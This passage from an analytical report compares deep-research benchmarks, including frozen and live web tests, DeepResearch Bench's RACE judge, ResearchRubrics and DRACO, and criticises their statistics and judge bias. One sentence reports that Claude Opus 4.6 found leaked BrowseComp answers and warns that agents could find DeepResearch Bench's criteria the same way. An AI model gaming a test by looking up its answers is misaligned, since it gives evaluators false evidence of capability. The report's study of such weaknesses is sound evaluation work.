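The lower frozen scores may mean that the crawl missed useful pages. Bosse and colleagues point out that a crawler can easily anticipate the path to the right answer but not the many paths to wrong ones, so the saved copy may also lack pages that would have misled an agent. This omission could raise scores and is harder to notice. They collected all their results within two months, while the copy was fresh, so the comparison doesn't show how well an older copy matches the live web. Newer models will also have learned facts from after the crawl, so the company expects to replace the copy periodically.

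### The products that could not use RetroSearch

Commercial products have their own search tools, so Bosse and colleagues could not connect them to RetroSearch. Instead, they ran 11 products by hand on the live web, once per task. They could use only 66 of the 89 tasks because the others depend on blocking pages that contain the answer. When OpenAI's deep research asked for clarification, they replied "You decide", and they accepted Gemini's research plans unchanged.

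The researchers then told each product to reformat its answer for their scoring software, which introduced new errors. In one case, a product found 19 links but included only 17 in the reformatted answer. The researchers corrected the mistakes they noticed.

ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary web search came first, ahead of OpenAI's deep research, which also used o3. One run on 66 tasks is weak evidence for that order. Like the short-answer tests, the benchmark gives deep-research systems no credit for the quality of their reports.

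FutureSearch has since expanded the benchmark to 169 tasks. Its leaderboard, last updated on June 10, 2026, lists only models run in FutureSearch's own set-up, not commercial research products. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.553, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.549. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are not listed. The top scores look low partly because some answers are debatable and the grading is imperfect. In 2025, Bosse and colleagues guessed that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8.

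### Training on simulated search

A saved copy of the web would be easier to trust if agents trained on one also did well on the live web. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tested this by training some agents with live search and others in a simulation that searched a local collection, to which they had added pages an agent would probably look for. On the live web, the untrained agent scored 27.5%, the agents trained with live search scored 35.4%, and those trained in simulation scored 38.2%. Searching cost $4,548 in live training and $17.52 in simulation. The researchers conclude that there is no gap between the two kinds of training, although they cite earlier work that did find one.

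This is good evidence that search skills learned on saved pages carry over to the live web. It is much weaker evidence that a test on saved pages scores agents accurately, because all three scores come from live tests. An agent could learn useful search skills in a simulation that would still rank two finished agents in the wrong order.

Ai2 also found that training with a weaker retriever produced agents that searched more persistently and did better on the live web. In BrowseComp-Plus, a weaker retriever only lowered scores. A poor search engine can therefore be useful for training but a bad choice for a test.

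### Tests that need the current web

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) reject fixed questions in *LiveResearchBench*, arguing that they leak into training data or go out of date, and that many real requests need current information. The benchmark's 100 tasks took more than 1,500 hours of human work. Some contain a placeholder that the tester replaces with the date of the test. One such task is to write a report for undergraduates on how artistic styles have developed up to that date.

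A fixed answer key would soon be wrong, so Wang and colleagues use checklists. For a request about the American market for enterprise AI services, one item is whether the report gives the market's size in 2024 and 2025. The item doesn't include the correct figures, so it won't go out of date, but a report with the wrong figures can pass it. A separate check of the citations might catch the error.

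Wang and colleagues tested 17 systems from 2025. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, they report that longer reports were not consistently better and that most systems were better at collecting information than at analysing it. A new test would not be directly comparable because, for example, a history of art up to December 2026 answers a slightly different request from one up to October 2025.

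Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, measured how much the changing web affects such scores. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip, and an automated judge checks claims against the cited pages as they are on the day of grading. The researchers graded one fixed set of outputs three times:

| When they graded the outputs | Mean score |
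|---|---|
| At first | 68.98% |
| After 20 days | 63.01% |
| After 30 days | 61.42% |

The outputs were identical each time, so the fall came from changes to the pages, such as a new price. Inconsistent grading was too small to explain it, since the mean varied by less than a point when the same judge graded one set of outputs five times. Huang and colleagues want the benchmark to reflect these changes, because an outdated recommendation is less useful to someone who acts on it. But if a tester graded one system's outputs immediately and an equally good system's outputs after a month's delay, the second system could score more than seven points lower.

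Huang and colleagues also ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each run promptly. This time the scores showed no systematic decline, and the ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 87% of the comparisons between pairs of agents came out in the same order. The changing web is therefore a manageable source of error, at least over a month, if testers run every system at about the same time and grade the results immediately. Saving the cited pages on the day of the run would also help, because graders could then distinguish claims that were always wrong from claims that have gone out of date.

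### When to freeze the web

A frozen corpus is the better choice for a developer who wants to know whether a new model or a new retriever caused an improvement, because they can change one and keep everything else the same. They can also repeat the test a year later on the same pages. On the live web, they would need many runs to be confident that a difference of a few points was real, and they still couldn't tell which part of the system caused it.

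The transport planner choosing between research subscriptions needs a live test. The request includes current bus prices, and a test on saved pages would penalise a system for finding this month's figures. Such a test also replaces the product's own search tools, which the planner would be paying for, with the tester's. For a product that can't be connected to saved pages, the fairest option is to run it and its competitors within the same few days, though the vendor may still update it without notice.

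## DeepResearch Bench: scoring a report against a reference report

Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Metastone Technology released DeepResearch Bench in 2025. It grades each report by comparing it with a reference report. An automated judge marks the two together, and the final score runs from 0 to 100, with 50 for a report exactly as good as the reference.

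### From 96,147 queries to 100 tasks

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted the tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* to cover subjects that people ask about. They started with 96,147 anonymised queries to a chatbot that can search the web. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, picked out the 44,019 queries that needed several rounds of searching, some analysis and a full report, then sorted them into 22 subject areas. Science and technology was among the most common, as was business and finance.

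The researchers divided 100 tasks among subjects in the same proportions as the queries, with half in Chinese and half in English. They asked specialists to write new tasks rather than reusing the queries. These specialists had doctorates or were senior practitioners with more than five years' experience. The researchers then screened the proposed tasks by hand for quality, clarity and complexity.

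The benchmark therefore reflects the subjects people ask about, but not how they word their requests. Du and colleagues wanted tasks that would test the limits of these systems, and a specialist's carefully worded task is probably clearer than the transport planner's request, which left out the size of the bus fleet. The filter also seems too loose, since 46% of the queries to a chatbot probably did not call for a full report. This matters little, because the filter affects only the mix of subjects. But 100 tasks in 22 subjects average four or five per subject, which is too few to score a system reliably in any one subject.

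### How RACE marks a report

Du and colleagues' grading method, RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation), scores a report on four dimensions: comprehensiveness (whether it covers the important areas), insight (how well it analyses causes, effects and trends), instruction-following (whether it answers the question) and readability.

The judge first weights each dimension by its importance to the task. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights. The judge's instructions include an example about investing in suburban charging points for electric cars, with weights of 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability. Insight gets the largest weight because the investor mainly needs a well-argued recommendation.

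Next, the judge writes several criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1 within each dimension. At this stage it has only the task, not the reports. For the planner's request, one criterion under comprehensiveness might be "covers the cost of chargers and hydrogen supply", with a weight of 0.2. The judge then uses the same criteria to score every system's report on that task.

Before the marking starts, a language model removes all citations from the report, because long or complicated ones can distort the judge's marks. The judge then reads the cleaned report and the reference together. For each criterion, it writes a short comparison and gives both reports a mark from 0 to 10. If *D*₁ to *D*₄ are a report's weighted average marks on the four dimensions, and *W*₁ to *W*₄ are the weights of those dimensions, the report's total is

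*S* = *W*₁*D*₁ + *W*₂*D*₂ + *W*₃*D*₃ + *W*₄*D*₄

and its final score is

100 × *S*(target) / (*S*(target) + *S*(reference))

where the target is the report under test. Here is an invented example for the bus request, with the weights from the charging-point example:

| Dimension | Weight | Target | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 7 | 9 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 8 | 7 |
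| Readability | 0.15 | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The target report's total of 7.2 is 90% of the reference report's 8.0, so the target scores 100 × 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0), or 47.4. If both reports had totalled 8.0, the target would have scored 50.

None of the four dimensions measures accuracy, and the judge reads text without citations. If a report gives half the true price of a hydrogen bus, it will lose marks only if the judge happens to notice. The benchmark has a separate citation test, FACT, but its results don't count towards the RACE score.

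### What the 2025 scores mean

The formula can also be reversed to show that a report with a score of *p*, written as a fraction, earned *p* / (1 − *p*) times as many points as the reference. The table applies this to the four deep-research products that Du and colleagues tested in April and early May 2025, when people had to collect many of the reports by hand.

| Product | RACE score | Approximate share of the reference |
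|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 48.88 | 96% |
| OpenAI deep research | 46.98 | 89% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 73% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 67% |

The scores are closer together than the judge's marks. Perplexity's score is 86% of Gemini's, but its marks were only about three-quarters of Gemini's. Du and colleagues advise readers to compare scores proportionally, which understates the gaps. They also liken scores of 45 and 50 to human marks of 90 and 100, although a score of 45 means a report earned about 82% of the reference report's marks.

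The percentages in the table are approximate because each published score is an average over 100 tasks. Suppose a system's report is half as good as the reference on one task and one and a half times as good on another. The two scores are 33.3 and 60, which average 46.7. Converting that average back gives 87.5%, although the reports equal the reference on average. A system whose quality varies from task to task therefore gets a slightly lower RACE score than a consistent system with the same average quality.

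A relative score can't show how hard a task is, either, because a hard task should make the reference report worse too. Every system scored below its own average on the Chinese transport tasks, and Du and colleagues concluded that those tasks were harder. But the low scores mean only that the reports fell further short of their references than usual, perhaps because Gemini had produced unusually good references on transport.

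### How often RACE agrees with experts

To check the method, the researchers recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise. Three of them graded reports from four systems on each of the 50 Chinese tasks, which took 225 hours in total. The four reports on each task form six pairs, so there were 300 pairs overall. RACE ranked the two reports in the same order as the experts in 71.33% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other 68.44% of the time.

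Du and colleagues emphasise that RACE agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the margin is less than three points, and the standard error on 300 pairs is about 2.6 points even if the pairs are treated as independent. Pairs from the same task share reports, so the true uncertainty is larger.

RACE may also have been measured against an easier target than the experts were. The researchers averaged three experts' scores to get the human preference, which smooths out individual quirks. They probably calculated the experts' own figure by comparing one expert with another, in which case it includes the quirks of both. The safer conclusion is that RACE agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other, at least on the Chinese tasks, since the researchers didn't run the same check on the English ones.

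An agreement rate near 70% is modest when guessing would give about 50%. On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts' marks were so inconsistent that Du and colleagues excluded those tasks from part of their analysis. On the other 37, the correlation between RACE's scores and the experts' averaged about 0.6. RACE is therefore a poor guide to which of two reports on a single task is better, and much of its value comes from averaging over many tasks.

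The most impressive result in the check is a 99.54% correlation between RACE's average score for each system and the experts' average, but it is based on only four pairs of numbers. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate above 95% about once in 40 tries. Each average also covers 50 tasks, so mistakes on individual tasks largely cancel out. Even a crude judge can rank four systems correctly when some are much better than others.

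The researchers' own tests of simpler methods make the weakness plain:

| Grading method | Agreement with experts on pairs | Correlation over the four averages |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.33% | 99.54% |
| RACE without weights | 71.11% | 99.69% |
| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.56% | 97.20% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.33% | 98.73% |
| RACE without a reference report | 66.56% | 97.46% |
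| One overall mark, with no criteria or reference | 58.89% | 98.89% |

The crudest method, prompting a model for a score out of ten, has a correlation of 98.89% but agrees with the experts on only 58.89% of pairs, so a poor judge can evidently still reach a correlation near 99%.

Removing the reference report lowered agreement by 4.8 points, more than removing any other single part of RACE. DeepResearch Bench's project page therefore describes the comparison as crucial. Du and colleagues explain that a judge that scores one report at a time tends to give everything a high mark, which hides differences between reports. A second report gives the judge a basis for marking some things down.

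The criteria seem to matter more than the reference, because RACE without a reference still did 7.7 points better than the crude prompt. The weights added only 0.2 points, or less than one pair in 300. The order of the reports had a larger effect than the weights, which suggests that the judge's marks depend a little on which report comes first.

### Gemini as reference, judge and winner

DeepResearch Bench used reports that Gemini Deep Research had written in April 2025 as its references. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind that product, and Gemini Deep Research ranked first. These three facts are an obvious reason to distrust the ranking, though they don't all matter equally.

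Gemini's score of almost 50 is unsurprising. The researchers collected the Gemini reports for the test on April 27–29, so they were probably comparing the product with itself, and two sets of reports from the same product should be about equally good. The main finding is that the other products scored lower, but bias could have contributed to this in two ways. The judge might prefer writing from its own model family (self-preference). The references might also have led it to treat Gemini's usual length and structure as the standard and mark down good reports that were organised differently.

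The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with three other judges on the human-graded reports. Gemini agreed with the experts on 71.33% of pairs, OpenAI's o4-mini on 70.89%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 70.78% and OpenAI's o3 on 68.11%. Gemini cost $0.13 per query and Claude cost $0.47. Only o4-mini was cheaper than Gemini, at $0.04.

These results answer part of the worry, because they show that the method doesn't depend on a Gemini judge and that Gemini was at least as good a choice as the others. But Du and colleagues report only how often each judge agreed with people, not how each judge ranked the products. Two judges can both agree with experts on 71% of pairs and still favour different companies in the remaining 29%. Rankings from o3 and Claude that also put Gemini first would have been much better evidence. Even then, every judge would have been comparing reports with Gemini's reference reports.

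The correlation over four averages is better evidence of how the experts scored Gemini relative to OpenAI than of the judge's quality. The four systems the experts graded were probably the four products in the 2025 table. If the experts had scored Gemini well below OpenAI, their averages could hardly have matched RACE's so closely.

A later result also counts against strong favouritism. According to Paper Notes' *DeepResearch Bench*, a summary of the paper's ICLR 2026 version, an open-source LangChain agent running on GPT-5 scored 50.60 and Gemini Deep Research scored 49.71. The Gemini judge could evidently place a system built on a competitor's model first. A small bias is harder to exclude, so I would not put much weight on Gemini's lead of less than two points over OpenAI in the original results.

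*DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), from the same research group, replaces Gemini's references with criteria drawn from reports by human experts.

### The change of judge in May 2026

The benchmark then had to find a new judge because Google announced that it would withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro on June 17, 2026. DeepResearch Bench told entrants about the change in April, and on May 11 it published a test of three possible replacements on 200 human-graded reports, again from 50 tasks and four systems.

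| Candidate judge | Agreement with experts on pairs | Correlation over the four averages | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.00% | 89.70% | 71.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.33% | 90.14% | 70.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.00% | 86.76% | 70.11 |

The composite is the plain average of four measures: the two in the table and two kinds of correlation within individual tasks. DeepResearch Bench reports that all three candidates beat the experts' pairwise agreement with each other, now given as 68.78%, by 1.3 to 3 points. Those margins compare different measures, because they subtract the experts' pairwise agreement from the candidates' composite scores. The correct comparison is slightly more favourable to the candidates, whose pairwise agreement is 2.2 to 4.2 points above the experts'.

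GPT-5.5 was a reasonable choice for the benchmark, but the evidence that it is the best of the three models is weak. It agreed with the experts on 219 of the 300 pairs, compared with 214 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 213 for Claude Opus 4.7, and a lead of five pairs could easily be chance.

On the composite score, GPT-5.5 is slightly worse than the old judge, which scored 72.56 in 2025. The decline comes entirely from the correlation over four systems' averages, which fell by almost ten points while the other three measures rose. A change in one system's average can shift such a correlation a lot. All three candidates fell to a similar level, so bias in GPT-5.5 towards OpenAI's product can't be the whole explanation.

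After the change, a Gemini model no longer judges Gemini's reports, but an OpenAI model now judges OpenAI's. The reference reports are still Gemini's from April 2025.

Scores from the two judges aren't directly comparable. Until the end of May, DeepResearch Bench accepted results from either judge, and its maintainers planned to show them on two leaderboards. From June, it accepted only results from GPT-5.5. The maintainers promised to regrade the systems in the original paper but asked other teams to resubmit their reports to stay on the list. A strong system may therefore be missing from the new leaderboard only because its developers didn't resubmit. The maintainers also changed the software that removes citations from very long reports, which is another reason not to mix old and new scores.

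Some researchers use neither official judge. For example, *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) reports DeepResearch Bench scores assigned by GPT-5.2. A score is hard to interpret without both the name of the judge and the date.

### Scores above 50

Many systems now score higher than the reference reports. The April scores below come from DeepResearch Bench, and the September scores come from the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Meituan ran its own LongCat system and the three best-known commercial products, and reproduced entries from the official leaderboard, including SPIA's.

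| System | RACE score | Approximate share of the reference | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoyi DeepResearch | 57.00 | 133% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2026 |
| Cellcog Max | 56.67 | 131% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2026 |
| Grep Deep Research | 56.23 | 128% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2026 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.25 | 123% | GPT-5.5 | September 2026 |
| SPIA | 55.12 | 123% | GPT-5.5 | September 2026 |
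| ChatGPT deep research | 54.95 | 122% | GPT-5.5 | September 2026 |
| Claude Research | 53.43 | 115% | GPT-5.5 | September 2026 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.21 | 101% | GPT-5.5 | September 2026 |

The highest published score may be the 58.03 that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report for DuMate-DeepResearch. It dates from June, around the time of the changeover, so it is safer not to rank it against either group without knowing which judge scored it.

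The official leaderboard in September also listed OpenAI's deep research at 47.84, seven points below Meituan's result for ChatGPT. The lower score probably comes from regrading the reports from spring 2025. Anyone who took it for the current product's score would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT still falls short of the references.

A score above 50 means that, on average, the judge preferred a system's reports to the ones Google's product wrote in April 2025. It doesn't mean that the reports are accurate, or that they are as good as an expert's, since no expert wrote the references. Gemini's score of 50.21 is rather surprising because it suggests that Google's product has barely improved in 17 months, though GPT-5.5 may give little credit for whatever has improved.

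The scale compresses scores at the top. No mark can exceed 10, so if the judge gives the reference 8 throughout, even a perfect report scores only 55.6. But the reference's marks aren't fixed, because the judge marks it again alongside each new report. A very good report may therefore gain twice, from its own high marks and from lower marks for the reference.

Small gaps between the leading systems mean little. LongCat leads ChatGPT by 0.30 points in a test run by LongCat's developer, Meituan. If a system's scores typically varied by five points from task to task, the standard error of its average over 100 tasks would be half a point, which is larger than that lead. On Meituan's in-house benchmark, ChatGPT was ahead by 0.55 points.

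Developers can also prepare for this test in ways that they can't for a new request from a client. The benchmark's public software includes all 100 tasks and the data for its criteria, and entrants generate the reports themselves. A developer could try several versions of a system and submit the reports that the judge scores highest. An agent that searches the live web could also find the criteria, much as Claude Opus 4.6 found leaked BrowseComp answers.

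A system can also adapt to the grading method without a leak. DuMate-DeepResearch writes its own quality criteria for each task, then uses them to guide its writing and decide when to stop. This is close to what the RACE judge does before it grades a report. Writing criteria first may well produce better reports, since a human consultant would benefit from thinking about what the client needs. But it could also produce reports that cover every likely criterion and give too little attention to the few points that matter most to the reader.

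The human check can't show which of these is happening. The experts graded reports from four systems, and if those were the four products in the 2025 table, all of them averaged below 50. Agreement between the benchmark and the experts in that range is weak evidence that people would prefer a report scoring 57 to one scoring 53. Testing that would require experts to grade reports from the current leaders.

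## ResearchRubrics and DRACO: grading reports with expert checklists

A judge can also grade a report item by item against a rubric, or checklist, instead of comparing it with another report. RACE also uses criteria for each task, but a model generates them. People write the rubrics for ResearchRubrics, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, and for DRACO, a benchmark from Perplexity, which sells a deep-research product.

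### How a checklist becomes a score

Each item has a weight, which is positive for a good feature and negative for a mistake. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, give item *i* a verdict *m*ᵢ of 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. If the item's weight is *w*ᵢ, the score is

*S* = (sum of all *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ) / (sum of the positive *w*ᵢ)

A report that has every listed feature and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 100%. Here is an invented checklist for the planner's bus request, with the verdicts on two reports:

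| Item | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a winter range measured in service | +5 | Yes | No |
| Includes the cost of chargers and hydrogen supply | +4 | Partly | Yes |
| Recommends one kind of bus | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| States the year of each price | +2 | No | Yes |
| Summarises the trials in a table | +1 | No | Yes |
| Presents a manufacturer's range as a measured one | −4 | No | Yes |

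The positive weights add up to 15. Report A earns 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 points, or 67%. Report B earns 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points but loses 4 for the mistake, which leaves 6, or 40%. If every good feature counted for one point and the mistake subtracted one, B would rank above A, with 3 out of 5 (60%) against 2.5 out of 5 (50%).

Most people would agree that in a cold city, winter range matters more than a summary table. Other weights are more debatable. A finance officer might reasonably swap the weights for winter range and price years, and the method offers no way to tell which weighting is right.

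Without the penalty, the two reports would tie at 67%, although B lacks the figure the planner needs most. In ResearchRubrics, a weight of 4 or 5 makes an item mandatory, meaning a report without it is fundamentally flawed. The formula doesn't enforce this, because a report can make up for a missing mandatory item with several optional ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish.

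### What the products of 2025 missed

ResearchRubrics has 101 tasks and 2,593 checklist items, with 20 to 43 items per task. The tasks cover nine areas, including AI, history, consumer research and current events. Many of the ideas came from user forums and question-and-answer sites. One person drafted each task and its checklist, a second revised both with the first, and a third reviewed the result independently. This took more than 2,800 hours, and no model wrote any of the items.

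The benchmark's "experts" were people with a strong scientific or technical background who chose subjects they knew. They weren't necessarily specialists, so a historian may not have written the history checklists. The checklists are therefore a better guide to what a well-informed reader would expect than to what a specialist would expect.

Sharma and colleagues tested three products as they were in 2025, once with partial credit and once counting "partly" as "no":

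| Product in 2025 | With partial credit | Without partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI deep research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The systems ranked in the same order both ways. Perplexity was clearly behind Gemini and OpenAI, but the gap between those two was too small to mean much on 101 tasks.

Implicit requirements and synthesis accounted for 45–50% of the failures. An implicit requirement is something a knowledgeable reader would expect without asking for it, such as the side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. Synthesis means connecting the sources instead of listing what each one contains. These percentages are shares of all failed items, so a category with many items will tend to have a large share even if agents do no worse on it. Implicit and explicit requirements are the two most common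 categories, but Sharma and colleagues put the failure rate for explicit requirements below 20%, so the agents evidently did find implicit ones harder.

Most of the missed implicit items were optional, while the missed explicit and synthesis items were more often mandatory. Scores also fell as tasks required more steps that depended on each other. The planner's request has such steps, because the winter range determines how many buses the city needs, which determines the cost. Covering several subjects at once caused less trouble.

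Sharma and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses come from the basic architecture of current systems. Three products from a single year are weak evidence for that, and DRACO's results count against it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 13 points higher there than Claude Opus 4.5, with the same search and coding tools and the same judge.

Longer reports also tended to score higher, but the relationship was fairly weak. The correlation between length and score was 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, and a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. A longer report has more chances to include a checklist item, whether or not the reader wants it.

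### Yes-or-no verdicts and partial credit

An automated judge has to apply each checklist item roughly as a person would. To check this, Sharma and colleagues had nine people and three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) grade all 303 reports, three reports for each task. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Macro F1 was 0.72–0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts but only 0.53–0.57 when "partly" was also an option.

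They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the test better at telling systems apart. That may be right, but the drop in agreement overstates the problem, because much of it may come from adding a third option. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would score about 0.5 with two options and 0.33 with three, a fall of 0.17. The real judges' agreement fell by 0.16 to 0.22.

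The wording of the checklist items also affected agreement. Adding short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study, raised agreement by one to four points. When a language model rewrote the items with more detail, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points, which is a reason to be cautious about using a model to improve an expert's checklist. But if the people had graded the original wording, part of the fall would come from judges answering a slightly different question.

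### How Perplexity turned requests into tasks

*DRACO* (2026) describes 100 tasks that began as requests from Perplexity's users. Perplexity sampled 1,000 difficult English requests from September and October 2025, counting a request as difficult if the user had given the previous answer a thumbs-down or reacted badly to it. A language model then removed personal details, added context, widened the scope, and kept only tasks that were objective, bounded and hard. Perplexity chose the final 100 to match the mix of subjects its users ask about, and its in-house experts reviewed them.

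The rewriting changed some requests a great deal. One began as a few phrases about the size of the industrial automation market, the adoption of robots and the implications for a sales rep. The rewriting added a focus on Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025 and a requirement to list Siemens's and ABB's contracts in two building projects there, with values and links. DRACO's tasks therefore reflect the topics people ask about much better than the way they write their requests.

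A detailed task is easier to grade, but it removes much of the need to work out what the user left unsaid, which is where the products did badly on ResearchRubrics. Requiring tasks to be objective has a similar drawback. Perplexity kept only tasks on which several experts would agree about what makes a good answer, a rule that could have excluded the planner's request.

Perplexity worked on the checklists with The LLM Data Company and 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. For each list, one specialist spent 45 to 60 minutes writing a draft with a model's help, and a second proposed revisions. Perplexity then ran its own product on the task. The product scored above 90% on about 45% of tasks, and these went back to the first specialist. Two more experts did a final review and returned about 10%.

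| Dimension | Items per task | Of which penalties | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | 0.4 | −500 to +20 |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | 1.1 | −100 to +10 |
| Presentation | 5.6 | 1.8 | −50 to +20 |
| Citations | 4.8 | 0.9 | −150 to +10 |

DRACO uses yes-or-no verdicts and a formula like the one above, except that a score can't fall below zero. The largest penalty, −500, is for dangerous medical recommendations and would bring a report's score to zero or close to it, however good the rest was. Outside medicine, penalties are usually between −10 and −25, so a report can more easily make up for a serious mistake.

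### The first DRACO results

Perplexity used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge, then graded the same systems with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores date from February 2026.

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 70.3% | 43.3% |
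| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 41.7% | 25.3% |

Perplexity's product ranked first with every judge. With the main judge, it scored almost 11 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it ran on, so its scaffold probably helped a good deal. The comparison doesn't include Anthropic's Research feature, which has no API of its own.

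*DRACO* gives a margin of only 0.2 to 0.4 points for each score in the first column, based on how much the score varied when the judge graded the same reports five times. The margin doesn't account for how scores would vary with a different set of 100 tasks from Perplexity. The real uncertainty is therefore much larger, and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.8-point lead over Gemini is weak evidence that it is better.

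All seven systems did best on presentation. Perplexity's newer version scored 90.3% on presentation, but 67.9% on factual accuracy and 64.6% on citations. Longer reports did not always score higher. OpenAI's o3 system wrote nearly three times as much as Perplexity's newer version but scored 18 points lower.

### Perplexity as author and competitor

Perplexity created the test, ran it and got the top score, so the test may favor its own product. Several of its choices reduce that concern. Specialists from outside the company wrote the checklists, and the tasks and grading software are public, so anyone can repeat the test. The main judge was a model from Google, which had a competing product in the test. Perplexity also sent back tasks on which its product did too well, and drew the original requests from cases in which its users were unhappy. Both steps probably lowered its own scores more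 than its competitors'.

Other choices favour Perplexity. The subjects match those its users ask about, and it presumably designs its product for those users. Perplexity also chose which details to add to the requests by studying which ones led to successful results on its own system, which could have moved the tasks towards that system's strengths.

The claim that Perplexity came first in all ten subjects is based on the better result from the company's two versions in each subject. The newer version lost to Claude Opus 4.6 on general knowledge and on searches for obscure facts. With about ten tasks per subject, neither the wins nor the losses are strong evidence.

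Perplexity trailed OpenAI by ten points on ResearchRubrics in 2025 but led it by 18 on DRACO. Much of this change may reflect real improvement, because Perplexity had moved to Claude models dating from November 2025 and February 2026, while the OpenAI system dated from June 2025. But it isn't possible to separate the effect of the better model from that of the choice of test.

### DRACO scores through 2026

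Google has since withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, so nobody can reproduce the original grading exactly. Anthropic uses its own Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge instead and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Perplexity's. By June 2026, Steel.dev listed scores from three judges:

| System | Score | Judge | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | Gemini 3 Pro | Perplexity |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | Gemini 3 Pro | Perplexity |
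| MiniMax M3 | 73.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 | MiniMax |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenRouter |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenRouter |

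Claude Opus 4.7 scores 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in this table, but different judges graded them, so the gap may not show how much the model improved in one release. Claude Opus 4.8 appears twice, with scores almost 22 points apart. The judge is probably the main reason, though Anthropic and OpenRouter may also have run the model differently.

Comparing models under the same judge is more informative. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 6.0 points with Anthropic's judge, and Fable 5 beat it by 6.5 with OpenRouter's, although Fable 5's content filters blocked seven of the 100 tasks. The two testers found similar improvements, but their absolute scores differed widely. Because the absolute score depends so much on the judge, 86.4% doesn't show that the benchmark is nearly solved.

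The current best DRACO score is probably somewhat higher than 86.4%. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 plot newer scores against cost but don't state them in the text. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 outperforms Fable 5 on most of its tests.

Anthropic also changed how it collects the reports. Earlier tests required the model to mark the start and end of its report with tags. Models sometimes omitted the tags when set to reason at length, and a complete report was then scored as empty. Starting with Claude Opus 5, the model saves its report to a file instead. Some earlier scores may therefore be a little lower than the reports deserved.

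### Whether judges favour their own models

Perplexity compared results from three judges. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 12 points, the score of OpenAI's o3 system fell by almost three, and the two swapped places. This seems at first to support the suspicion that an Anthropic judge favors Anthropic's models. Perplexity describes the ranking as stable, but that is true only of the top four systems.

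Scores from the third judge, GPT-5.2, complicate the explanation. GPT-5.2 graded every system more harshly than Gemini did, but its score was only 15 points lower for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 20 points lower for OpenAI's o3 system. That also put Claude ahead, by 0.2 points, and there is no obvious reason for an OpenAI judge to favour Claude. Gemini may have graded Claude's reports unusually harshly, or judges from several companies may favour Claude's style.

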